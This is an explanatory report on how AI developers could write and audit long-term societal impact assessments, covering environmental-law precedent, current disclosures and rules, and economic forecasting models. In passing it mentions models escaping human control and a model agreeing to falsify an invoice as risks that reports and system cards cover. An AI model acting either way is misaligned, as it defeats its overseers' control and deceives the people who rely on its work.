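# Long-term societal impact assessments for AGI research: what they would cover and how they could be audited

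## What a long-term societal impact assessment is

A societal impact assessment is a structured, published account of the effects a project is likely to have on people who are not party to it, made early enough to influence decisions. For artificial intelligence (AI), a developer would write the assessment, covering what its work may do to the economy, social life and human thinking over years or decades. A developer here means a company or laboratory that trains general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and includes the models behind today's chatbots and agents. Several developers also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work.

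An assessment has to state its own definition of AGI because people disagree about what the term means. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects some of the competing definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other definitions set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. A developer that defined AGI by 10% growth and then forecast that AGI would bring fast growth would only be repeating its definition. METR settles on AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. This definition still doesn't specify whether "automates" means that the system could do the work or that employers have actually handed it over, and the two would have very different effects on jobs and wages.

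### The environmental model

The impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (as amended to 2025) has required U.S. federal agencies to attach a "detailed statement" to proposals for major actions that would significantly affect the environment. According to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, no earlier federal statute had used this "impact statement" approach.

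The statement must cover the action's reasonably foreseeable effects, the harms that would be unavoidable if it went ahead, and a range of alternatives that includes doing nothing. It must also weigh short-term uses against long-term productivity and list any irreversible commitments of resources. The agency in charge must consult other agencies with relevant expertise and publish their comments with the statement. If the effects are not significant, or their significance is unknown, a shorter document of up to 75 pages is usually enough. The full statement may be up to 150 pages long, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity.

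Nothing in the act stops a harmful project. It obliges agencies to consider environmental effects and mandates no particular result, as the White House's environmental advisers note in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court took the same view in 2025. SCOTUSblog quotes its opinion that the law is "purely procedural" and that an agency may decide that other values outweigh the environmental costs. So an impact assessment is not a licence. Whatever influence it has comes from making someone write the effects down, and show them to outsiders, while the decision is still open. (Whether the predictions turn out to be accurate is a separate matter.)

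*Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*, a guide from the field's professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), defines impact assessment more generally as the process of identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating a proposal's effects before anyone makes major decisions or commitments. Guides differ on the order of the steps, but most include something like the eight below. An invented developer, Fennimore, will show what the steps would involve for AI. It plans to train a model that can do most accounting work.

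1. Scoping: deciding which effects and which people to cover. Fennimore could look at accountants only, or also at their clients, the tax authorities and students choosing a degree.
2. Baseline: describing the course of events without the project, against which to measure its effect. Ordinary software was already changing bookkeeping, so the right comparison is with the number of bookkeepers there would have been, and today's number is only a starting point.
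3. Prediction: estimating what the project will change. Fennimore might begin with exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up (theoretical exposure) or that researchers already see it doing (observed exposure). It could then write scenarios, which are described courses of events used to ask "what if", with or without a probability attached. Or it could give probability forecasts, which others can later grade with a proper scoring rule, a method of marking under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe.
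4. Significance: judging which effects matter, and how much. IAIA applies this judgement to the effects that remain after mitigation.
5. Alternatives: comparing the plan with other ways of reaching the same end, and with not going ahead. Fennimore could sell the model only as an assistant to qualified accountants, for example.
6. Mitigation: finding measures to avoid, reduce or offset the harm, such as paying for trainee posts.
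7. Consultation: asking the people affected, and dealing with their answers in the document itself.
8. Monitoring: watching what happens afterwards. This makes possible an ex-post audit, a later comparison of what the assessment predicted with what happened.

The second and eighth steps depend on each other. *International Principles For Social Impact Assessment* (Vanclay, 2003) lists collecting baseline data among the assessor's tasks, so that others can later evaluate and audit both the project and the assessment. If Fennimore records nothing about trainee hiring before its release, no one will be able to reconstruct the figures properly ten years later.

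U.S. federal law also addresses the concern about companies assessing themselves. A project's sponsor may draft the statement, but the agency in charge must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. An AI developer that writes an assessment voluntarily has no such agency overseeing it. The closest substitute is assurance, in which an independent professional states a conclusion, with a stated level of confidence, about whether readers can rely on a report.

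Assurance and ex-post audits both differ from most of what people now call AI auditing. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) uses a broad definition of an audit as an independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. An audit can happen before a system is in use (ex ante), during its design, or once it is running (ex post). In the paper's own method, which is ex post, outside auditors interview the people behind an AI project about its governance, its data and its social, environmental and economic impacts. This is much easier than Fennimore's task because the project already exists and has a stated purpose.

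### Four documents that people confuse with it

AI developers already publish many documents, some of which superficially resemble impact assessments. The table shows what Fennimore would put in each kind of document about its accounting model.

| Document | Subject | What Fennimore's version would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk report | Whether the company's models could contribute to mass harm, given its safeguards | Whether a model with access to thousands of firms' books could help someone cripple a payment system, or could itself escape human control |
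| System card | A model's published test results | Scores on accounting exams, error rates in reconciling ledgers, how often the model agrees to falsify an invoice |
| Usage report | What customers do with the model | The share of requests about tax or payroll, by country, and how often users hand over a whole task |
| Prospectus | What investors need to know before they buy shares | Expected revenue from accountancy firms, competitors, the risk of lawsuits over wrong tax returns |
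| Societal impact assessment | Effects on people outside the transaction, compared with a baseline | A range for accounting jobs and pay in five and fifteen years, where future accountants would learn the trade, whether company accounts would become more reliable, and what Fennimore would change as a result |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas in more than 200 pages, from biological and cyber risks to the welfare of the model itself. It includes tests on professional work, including a benchmark of legal tasks, and tests of how the model responds to users who talk about suicide. All of this concerns the model's behaviour. A high score on legal tasks is a reason to ask what will happen to paralegals, but none of the seven areas is employment or society at large.

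Catastrophic-risk reports cover more than one model at a time, but only certain kinds of harm. Anthropic published its first under the current version of its safety policy in February 2026. The report assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's AI systems pose, given their capabilities and the measures in place, and it deliberately covers only a few especially salient dangers. Such a report would not cover a slow decline in bookkeeping jobs, however many people it affected.

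Usage reports come closest to such an assessment because they supply evidence it could draw on. But they describe only users, so they leave out people like a bookkeeper whose clients have all switched to the model.

The prospectus uses a different test for what to include, financial materiality, which depends only on whether a matter is important to investors. In American securities law the usual wording, from a 1976 Supreme Court case, is whether a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Under impact materiality, a company must report a matter if it is important to the people affected. Suppose accountancy firms that buy Fennimore's model cut 40,000 trainee posts. For investors this is, if anything, a sign of healthy demand, so the prospectus could leave it out. Under impact materiality it would be near the top of the list. A dispute with Fennimore's cloud supplier would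 pass only the financial test, and wrong tax returns would probably pass both. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules apply both tests, an approach called double materiality.

A weakness of impact materiality is that it can let in everything. Vanclay reports the view among practitioners that all issues affecting people, directly or indirectly, are pertinent. This gives a long but finite list for a dam, but it doesn't help assessors decide what to leave out for a technology that a billion people might use. They must rely mostly on judging which effects are significant. For that judgement, Vanclay suggests looking at how the effects fall on different groups, and above all at the burden on vulnerable ones.

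### Economic, social and cognitive effects

Economic effects are changes in work, incomes, prices and ownership. For example, an accountancy firm that used to hire twenty trainees a year might hire four, and a corner shop that could never afford an accountant might get a correct tax return for a few dollars.

Social effects are changes in how people live with and treat one another. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may see less of his neighbours, or he may see more of them because he has got back into the habit of conversation. Employers may stop taking a well-written application letter as a sign of the applicant's effort.

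Cognitive effects are the ways using AI changes what people know, what they remember, what they can do unaided, and what they judge for themselves. An auditor who has always let a model reconcile the accounts may fail to notice when a figure is wrong. A student who can ask for a fifth explanation of the same equation may learn algebra she would otherwise have given up on.

Traditional social impact assessment has less to offer on this last kind. Vanclay sorts social impacts under eight headings, including way of life, culture, community, political systems and health. None is about skill or memory, though his longer list of neighbouring fields includes psychological impacts and human capital. His account is more useful on how the kinds of impact connect. A change in one domain sets off changes in others, and he asks assessors to trace these pathways to the second order and beyond. In Fennimore's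 case, the drop in trainee posts is an economic effect, but in fifteen years it could mean fewer people able to check a set of accounts and, after that, less trust in the accounts.

### Why research is harder to assess than a dam

The uses of a research result are mostly unknown when the work begins, whereas a dam has a site, a height and a purpose, and engineers know roughly what the water will do. Fennimore at least has accounting in mind, but a developer training a general-purpose model could not list the occupations the model will affect, and a method the developer publishes may end up in products it never hears about.

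Other developers also complicate the choice of baseline. Suppose four developers are ready to release equally good accounting models, which together would remove 100,000 jobs. Each can correctly say that if it didn't release its model, the other three would serve the same customers and the same jobs would be lost. Against that baseline, each developer's effect is zero, so four honest assessments add up to no effect. If each instead uses a world without any such models as its baseline, each reports the full 100,000 and the total is four times too high. This is a problem of attribution, which means deciding how much of a change is due to AI, or to one developer's AI. Environmental assessors faced a similar problem long ago and responded by assessing cumulative effects, which are the effects of a project added to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects.

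The third difficulty is that the effects depend on other people's choices. Fennimore's customers, not Fennimore itself, will dismiss bookkeepers. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes how American courts handled a similar problem with an 88-mile railway in Utah, meant to carry crude oil towards distant refineries. An appeals court held that the federal railway board should have assessed the extra drilling at one end and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none in May 2025. It held that an agency need not analyse separate projects that lie outside its authority and that third parties might start. Pollution that drifts downwind from the project itself may still count, and agencies remain free to assess more than the law requires.

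If a developer limited its assessment as narrowly as the Court allowed the railway board to, it would have almost nothing left to assess, because third parties control hiring, teaching and friendship. US practice has since narrowed further. The Council on Environmental Quality confirmed in January 2026 that it had withdrawn its government-wide rules, which had required agencies to consider cumulative effects for most of the period since 1978. A month later the Interior Department dropped its own requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). An AI assessment can follow the steps of the environmental model, but Vanclay's wider standard is the better guide for indirect effects.

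Timing makes all of this worse. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people could still change its course cheaply, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

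Collingridge thought that decision-makers should favour choices that would be tolerable if they turned out wrong, and keep the means of correcting them, rather than try harder to predict. A useful assessment would therefore list the steps that would be hard to reverse, as American law has required of agencies from the start. Such a list needs much less foresight than a forecast of accounting jobs in fifteen years, which may well be the least reliable page in Fennimore's document. Fennimore can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files it has put online for anyone to copy. A decade without training accountants would also be hard to reverse, because few people would be left to teach new ones.

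## Proposals for such assessments and what developers report now

No law requires an AI developer to publish an assessment like the one Fennimore would write. But several people and organisations have asked for parts of one, and developers already publish some of the material it would include.

### Who has asked for what

The proposal closest to a societal impact assessment is a "Public Risk Statement" for everyone other than investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argued that Anthropic should file this document in addition to the prospectus for its share offering. Anthropic filed the prospectus on October 26, 2026, and the article appeared four days later.

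Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Risks take up about 30% of the filing and include job losses and the concentration of power. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, doesn't accuse the company of hiding its risks. But the filing presents them all as possible costs to Anthropic, which is how financial materiality works. By Chakravorti's count, it mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and the loss of skills not at all.

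Chakravorti compares the prospectus with a register of AI risks that he has compiled with the charity Oxfam to find what is missing. The register's 103 entries come from investigations, court cases, press coverage and technical reports, and they record how severe each risk is, who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. A Public Risk Statement would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti also wants to know whether the productivity gains that customers pay Anthropic for depend on poor oversight.

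None of the three examples involves an Anthropic product, which is a problem for using the register this way. The Dutch and Polish cases concerned much narrower systems, and the Kenyan worker was labelling text for OpenAI. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it can't account for what other organisations' software did. The register also draws on harms that people have already suffered, so a statement based on it would mostly cover past harms and wouldn't help anyone estimate, for example, how many accounting graduates will find a first job in 2035.

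His legal argument is stronger. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to the cover of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its chosen public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served those affected people. Anthropic therefore already has a basic duty to report on outsiders, and Chakravorti is asking for much fuller reports.

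The weakness is that the company largely chooses how to measure its own success. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in doing so. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit starts to cost money. She also doubts that people immersed in Silicon Valley would always ask the right questions about what the public benefit is. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the corporate form allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. A bookkeeper who has lost her clients to an AI model is one of the people "materially affected", but that gives her no say in the company.

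More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to a set of AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They treated assessing and forecasting AI's effects on economic, social and political life as a central goal of risk assessment, and judged that current research badly neglects it. They suggested testing AI systems the way drugs are tested, first with a small group under controlled conditions, then with gradually wider use while watching for side effects. They also wanted researchers to consider the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI. The group addressed technical research but not policy, so its agreement doesn't require anyone to do the work or publish it.

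In its June *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) calls on the US government to require AI labs, itself included, and other firms to report on "deployment patterns and workforce effects". It wants directly observable measures, such as how many workers use AI, how intensively they use it, and how productive they are at different levels of adoption. The paper also proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy by sector and flag early signs of trouble.

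These statistics would be valuable, and Anthropic acknowledges that data from one company can't replace them, but they would describe only the present. Anthropic doesn't call for developers to publish forecasts, and says in the same paper that it can't confidently predict AI's capabilities even a few years ahead. Its policy recommendations assume only the AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year.

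Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring large developers to publish regular reports on catastrophic risk and have an independent evaluator review them. Repeated violations would bring rising fines tied to worldwide revenue. The proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic also calls for workforce reporting, but without independent review or fines.

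### What developers disclose now

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, carried out the largest survey so far of what developers say about their models' social impact. They collected the reports that developers had released with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They then scored this material on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
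- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the subject, 1 if it had only a vague mention, 2 if it gave a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context.

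Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations. These averages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, so studies that covered none of them were unlikely to turn up, but a developer that reported nothing on a subject received a zero. The comparison between developers doesn't have this problem. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

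Some scores have also fallen. Reporting on environmental costs averaged 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only five and eleven models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Developers used to publish these figures, so lack of knowledge can't explain the decline. The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stopped reporting on it to avoid looking bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

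Outsiders can discover some of what developers leave out of their reports. They can test a model for bias if they have access to it, but only the developer knows how many people it hired to label data, in which countries and on what terms. Just 8% of the developers' reports gave any of this information.

These scores cover only the easier part of an impact assessment. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality, work and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. Nearly everything in Fennimore's assessment would fall into that category. Reuel and colleagues also scored only whether information was reported, not whether the evaluation behind it was sound.

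Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) comes closer to covering the wider effects. The Partnership, a nonprofit that several AI companies helped to found, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure the progress of 13 organisations. For each of four practices, it rated the leaders and the rest of the field separately.

The leaders had made significant progress on sharing information about how people use their models. Their progress was moderate on the other three practices, which were supporting research into societal impact after release, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field had made limited progress on incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. (The Partnership's summary gives two different ratings, "limited" and "moderate", for the rest of the field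 on usage information.)

According to Partnership on AI, the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still can't tell how common harms and serious incidents are or how AI has affected society more broadly. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level workers but haven't published research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. The Partnership is also concerned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure by companies, which does little to build public trust.

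### What the rules require

Binding rules could in principle fill these gaps. The table compares the main ones and a bill that would add a duty to report on jobs.

| Rule | Who reports | Effects covered | Looking forward or back |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most powerful models; the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk: broadly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | Forward in safety frameworks and release reports, back in incident reports |
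| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Similarly severe harms | Forward in safety frameworks, back in incident reports |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Developers that sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act; the safety chapter covers only the most capable models | Four named "systemic" risks (mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and others that the developer identifies | Mostly forward, back for serious incidents |
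| Delaware's public benefit corporation law | Public benefit corporations, to their shareholders | The chosen public benefit and the interests of people materially affected | Back, at least every two years |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (a bill in the US Congress) | Federal agencies and listed companies, about their own workforces | Layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled posts due substantially to AI | Back, every quarter |

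California's omission of economic effects goes back to advice that Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of academics on how the state should govern the most advanced models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes AI's effects on labour and the future of work, and the environmental impact of data centres. It does list "downstream impacts" among the subjects on which the public lacks information, and it proposes a system for reporting harms that appear after release. SB 53, which became law three months later, requires incident reports only for critical safety incidents.

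Anthropic notes that California and New York now require safety frameworks and system cards. If accountancy firms cut 40,000 trainee posts after buying Fennimore's model, neither state's law would require Fennimore to report the cuts, because no single incident would have killed anyone or destroyed anything.

The European rules are broader. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Under the code, developers should also look beyond the four named risks, for example to risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. A conscientious developer could therefore include the lost trainee posts in its European risk assessment.

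It could also easily leave them out. The developer makes the initial decision about which risks count as systemic, and the definition applies only to risks specific to the most capable models. The full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get a summary at most. Harmful manipulation is the named risk closest to a cognitive effect, but it concerns models that distort people's beliefs or behaviour, so it wouldn't cover an auditor who gradually forgets how to check accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with the largest online platforms, which must assess their effects on matters such as elections and mental health every year and submit to independent audits.

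American legislators have mostly looked to employers for information on AI's effects on work. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research institute GovAI, covers six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to improve data on AI and the workforce and to support training. GovAI thinks a fuller response would include planning for a drastic transformation of the labour market. A developer's forecast would be most useful for that planning.

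The most detailed reporting proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, employers would send quarterly figures to the Department of Labor, which would publish summaries and analyse net employment trends twice a year. The labour secretary would decide how far to include unlisted companies. A listed AI developer would have to report how many of its own staff it had replaced with AI, but wouldn't have to estimate how many workers its models had displaced elsewhere.

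Binding duties on developers therefore centre on catastrophic risk. In Europe a developer has some room to include slower social and economic effects, but can mostly decide for itself whether to include them. Delaware's law isn't limited to catastrophes, but it covers only companies that choose this legal form, and they can set their own measures of success. No rule in the table requires a developer to forecast the long-term effects of its models on jobs, relationships or skills.

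Voluntary schemes don't require this either. The G7's reporting framework invites organisations to describe how they manage AI risks. Anthropic's entry, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), begins with how the company defines and classifies those risks. That describes Anthropic's procedures, not the effects its products will have on society.

### How close any developer has come

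No developer appears to have published a full societal impact assessment. One could have been missed, but the Partnership's review of 13 organisations would probably have found any that existed by then. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of AI and work, and Anthropic has also produced several other parts of such an assessment separately.

Its most forward-looking work is a set of economic scenarios. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model what AI could do to growth, wages and unemployment between 2026 and 2030 in three cases, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. In the modest case, AI raises unemployment by about a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter their own expectations and see the economy that would follow. In the fastest-growth scenarios, wages and job prospects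 worsen for knowledge workers, even though society as a whole becomes far richer.

This work supplies some of the predictions that an assessment would need, but it covers only economic effects in the United States, and only through 2030. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. They also concern AI in general, so they don't show what difference Anthropic makes by training a particular model.

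Anthropic regularly publishes data on how people use its models, which could support monitoring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior technical posts make up a shrinking share of the company's own hiring. The *Economic Policy Framework* proposes many mitigation measures, but most are for governments to carry out.

Anthropic has also done a little of the consultation, surveying nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 for the first *Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency" at 56%. No rule in the table requires developers to forecast effects like cognitive dependency. But the survey asked about general hopes and fears rather than a specific plan that the company could still change.

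The title of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sounds the most like a full assessment. The company intends to publish one every year. The report measures progress towards five goals, or "pillars", and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Two goals concern society at large: that AI expands prosperity and human flourishing, and that everyone shares its benefits. The report covers each of these in about two pages.

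Chakravorti says that Anthropic's disclosures on public benefit describe effort rather than results, which isn't entirely fair to the new report. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, which is a result with a rough baseline. But her examples are all benefits, mostly to people who use Claude or to those they serve. An assessment would also have to look for people who lose out and measure their losses against a baseline.

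Anthropic's research agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026), comes closer to covering the full range of subjects. It sets out questions for the company's research group on AI's effects on the world. One is how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the junior work that people used to learn from, which is almost exactly Fennimore's trainee problem. Others are what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models, and how to detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer to AI.

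The Institute says it will publish more detailed and frequent data on jobs and AI use, research on where society most needs protection from new security threats, and information on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work. It makes no similar promise about beliefs or critical thinking. Anthropic says the Institute's work will influence company decisions, possibly including how it releases technology. But the agenda doesn't commit the company to an assessment before it trains or releases a model, so the link between the research and those decisions remains informal.

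### Objections to a legal duty

Critics of the jobs bill say it would burden employers, according to Chicago Policy Review. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggests a cheaper alternative. The government could require AI companies to disclose usage by industry and type of firm, since they already collect the data.

This reply works well for usage figures but less well for a full assessment, which would also require the developer to commission forecasts and consult people outside the company. Reuel and colleagues warn that heavier reporting requirements could burden smaller developers most. A size threshold would solve much of that problem. Anthropic's proposals on catastrophic risk would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and a team of economists is a minor expense for a company of that size.

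Concerns about liability are harder to dismiss. Chakravorti found a warning from Anthropic in the prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Suppose Fennimore honestly forecasts that its model will eliminate 40,000 trainee posts, then releases it anyway. Lawyers for the trainees can quote the forecast to show that the company knew, which they couldn't do with a rival that made no forecast. Publishing bad news also brings bad publicity that a silent rival would avoid.

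Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report in good faith. American securities law similarly protects forecasts to investors if the company labels them as forecasts and explains what could go wrong. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A safe harbour for social forecasts would have to require a record of the evidence and assumptions, or it would also protect careless forecasts.

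A duty on every large developer would also reduce the disadvantage of being honest. Anthropic similarly argues that rules to slow the rollout of AI when job losses become severe must apply to all firms, because a firm that holds back alone loses the market to those that don't. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more hopeful about voluntary disclosure. He told Ortutay that listed companies will reveal more about AI because so many people will be asking questions and because the companies want investors' trust. That may work for matters investors care about, but they have less reason to ask what happens to trainee accountants.

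The objection with the most evidence behind it is that job changes are hard to attribute to AI. The jobs bill would have employers count the changes due "substantially" to AI, but leaves open what that means. Some companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Even honest companies could reach different answers, since a firm may cut a job because of weak sales, a new manager and a new AI model all at once. Humlum expects a bias towards blaming AI because it is so prominent. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace.

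Humlum would still collect the employers' answers, but only as an early sign of where to look, alongside other measures. He prefers to estimate the effect itself by comparing employment in workplaces that adopted AI to different degrees, as he and Emilie Vestergaard did with Danish records. With this method, no employer has to decide why a particular person lost a job. The reporting Anthropic wants would help with this kind of research because it consists of observable measures such as usage.

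Attribution is less of a problem for a forecast if the developer keeps two estimates separate. Fennimore could give a range for accounting jobs given the overall spread of AI, then state how much difference its own model would make and what it assumed about its competitors. Readers who rejected the second estimate could still use the first.

A duty might also produce documents that satisfy the law but contain little information. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising the gaps they found could likewise encourage companies to fill them superficially. Long-term forecasts are especially vulnerable to this problem. The statement "AI may affect employment in some occupations" is true and safe from lawsuits, but it is useless and would score 1 on the survey's scale. A law requiring more would have to specify which occupations to cover, over how many years, against what baseline, and how wide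 a range to give.

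## Economic models that turn task automation into growth and wage forecasts

Fennimore would need a way to calculate a range for accounting jobs or pay in fifteen years. Economists usually start by estimating which tasks AI can do, how many of those tasks employers will hand over to it, and how much money that will save. They then use a model of the whole economy to convert the savings into a forecast of output and, with further assumptions, of wages and employment. Published results range from less than 1% of extra productivity over a decade to growth of more than 20% a year. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which tasks will still need people.

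### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. He estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly the saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. If accounting were 2% of the economy and AI cut its costs by 10%, overall productivity would rise by 0.2%.

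The calculation has four steps:

1. AI could do or speed up 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. This comes from ratings that researchers made in 2023 of what language models could help with.
2. Employers would find it worthwhile to use AI for only about 23% of those tasks within ten years, a proportion taken from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, the average from two early experiments on writing and customer support. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
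4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

An earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the context, and there is no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from.

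This estimate is now historical. Its savings figures are from the chatbots of 2023, which helped people with short tasks, while current models complete much longer tasks on their own. The formula still works with other inputs, as the two illustrations in the table show, though neither is a forecast.

| Inputs | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
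| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Illustration: employers use AI for every exposed task, but savings stay the same | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Illustration: AI affects twice as many tasks again and saves about twice as much | 40% | 30% | 12% |

The illustrations come to about 0.3% and 1.1% a year. An extra 1.1% a year would be a large change for a rich country, and many people would now find the inputs behind it plausible. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's two quantities with newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

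*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecasts a much larger gain, about 20% over ten years. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in leading models cut the time a task took by 8%. The paper uses this rate to project an average productivity boost of 175% over the decade. The 20% gain is about 30 times Acemoglu's. The larger productivity boost accounts for a factor of about seven, and the rest comes from counting all the exposed tasks, including those that Acemoglu thought employers wouldn't find worth automating.

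The formula works less well for a boost this large. For small changes, a productivity gain and a cost saving are almost equal, but a saving can't exceed 100%. If a 175% boost means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, each unit of work costs about 64% less. Entering 64% instead of 175% reduces the resulting gain from 20% to about 7%. An outsider checking a developer's forecast would need to know which figure the developer had used.

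The formula also covers only savings on existing work, so it leaves out new discoveries. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that AI could double productivity growth just by letting more fields of research make advances with computing power. The formula leaves out slow damage to collective knowledge too. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) says most economic models of AI overlook this damage.

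A productivity figure is a poor guide to what happens to jobs. AI that saves 50% on a tenth of all tasks and AI that saves 10% on half of them both give a gain of 5%, but the first could eliminate some occupations while the second might only shorten everyone's workday a little. Employment also depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If Fennimore's model halves the hours needed for a tax return, and lower prices lead customers to buy twice as many, accountants will work as many hours as before, but if customers buy no more, half of that work disappears.

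### How output can rise while wages collapse

A wage forecast needs a model in which machines and people compete for tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. A rising threshold marks the hardest task that machines can do. Firms use machines or people, whichever is cheaper, for tasks below the threshold and need people for the rest.

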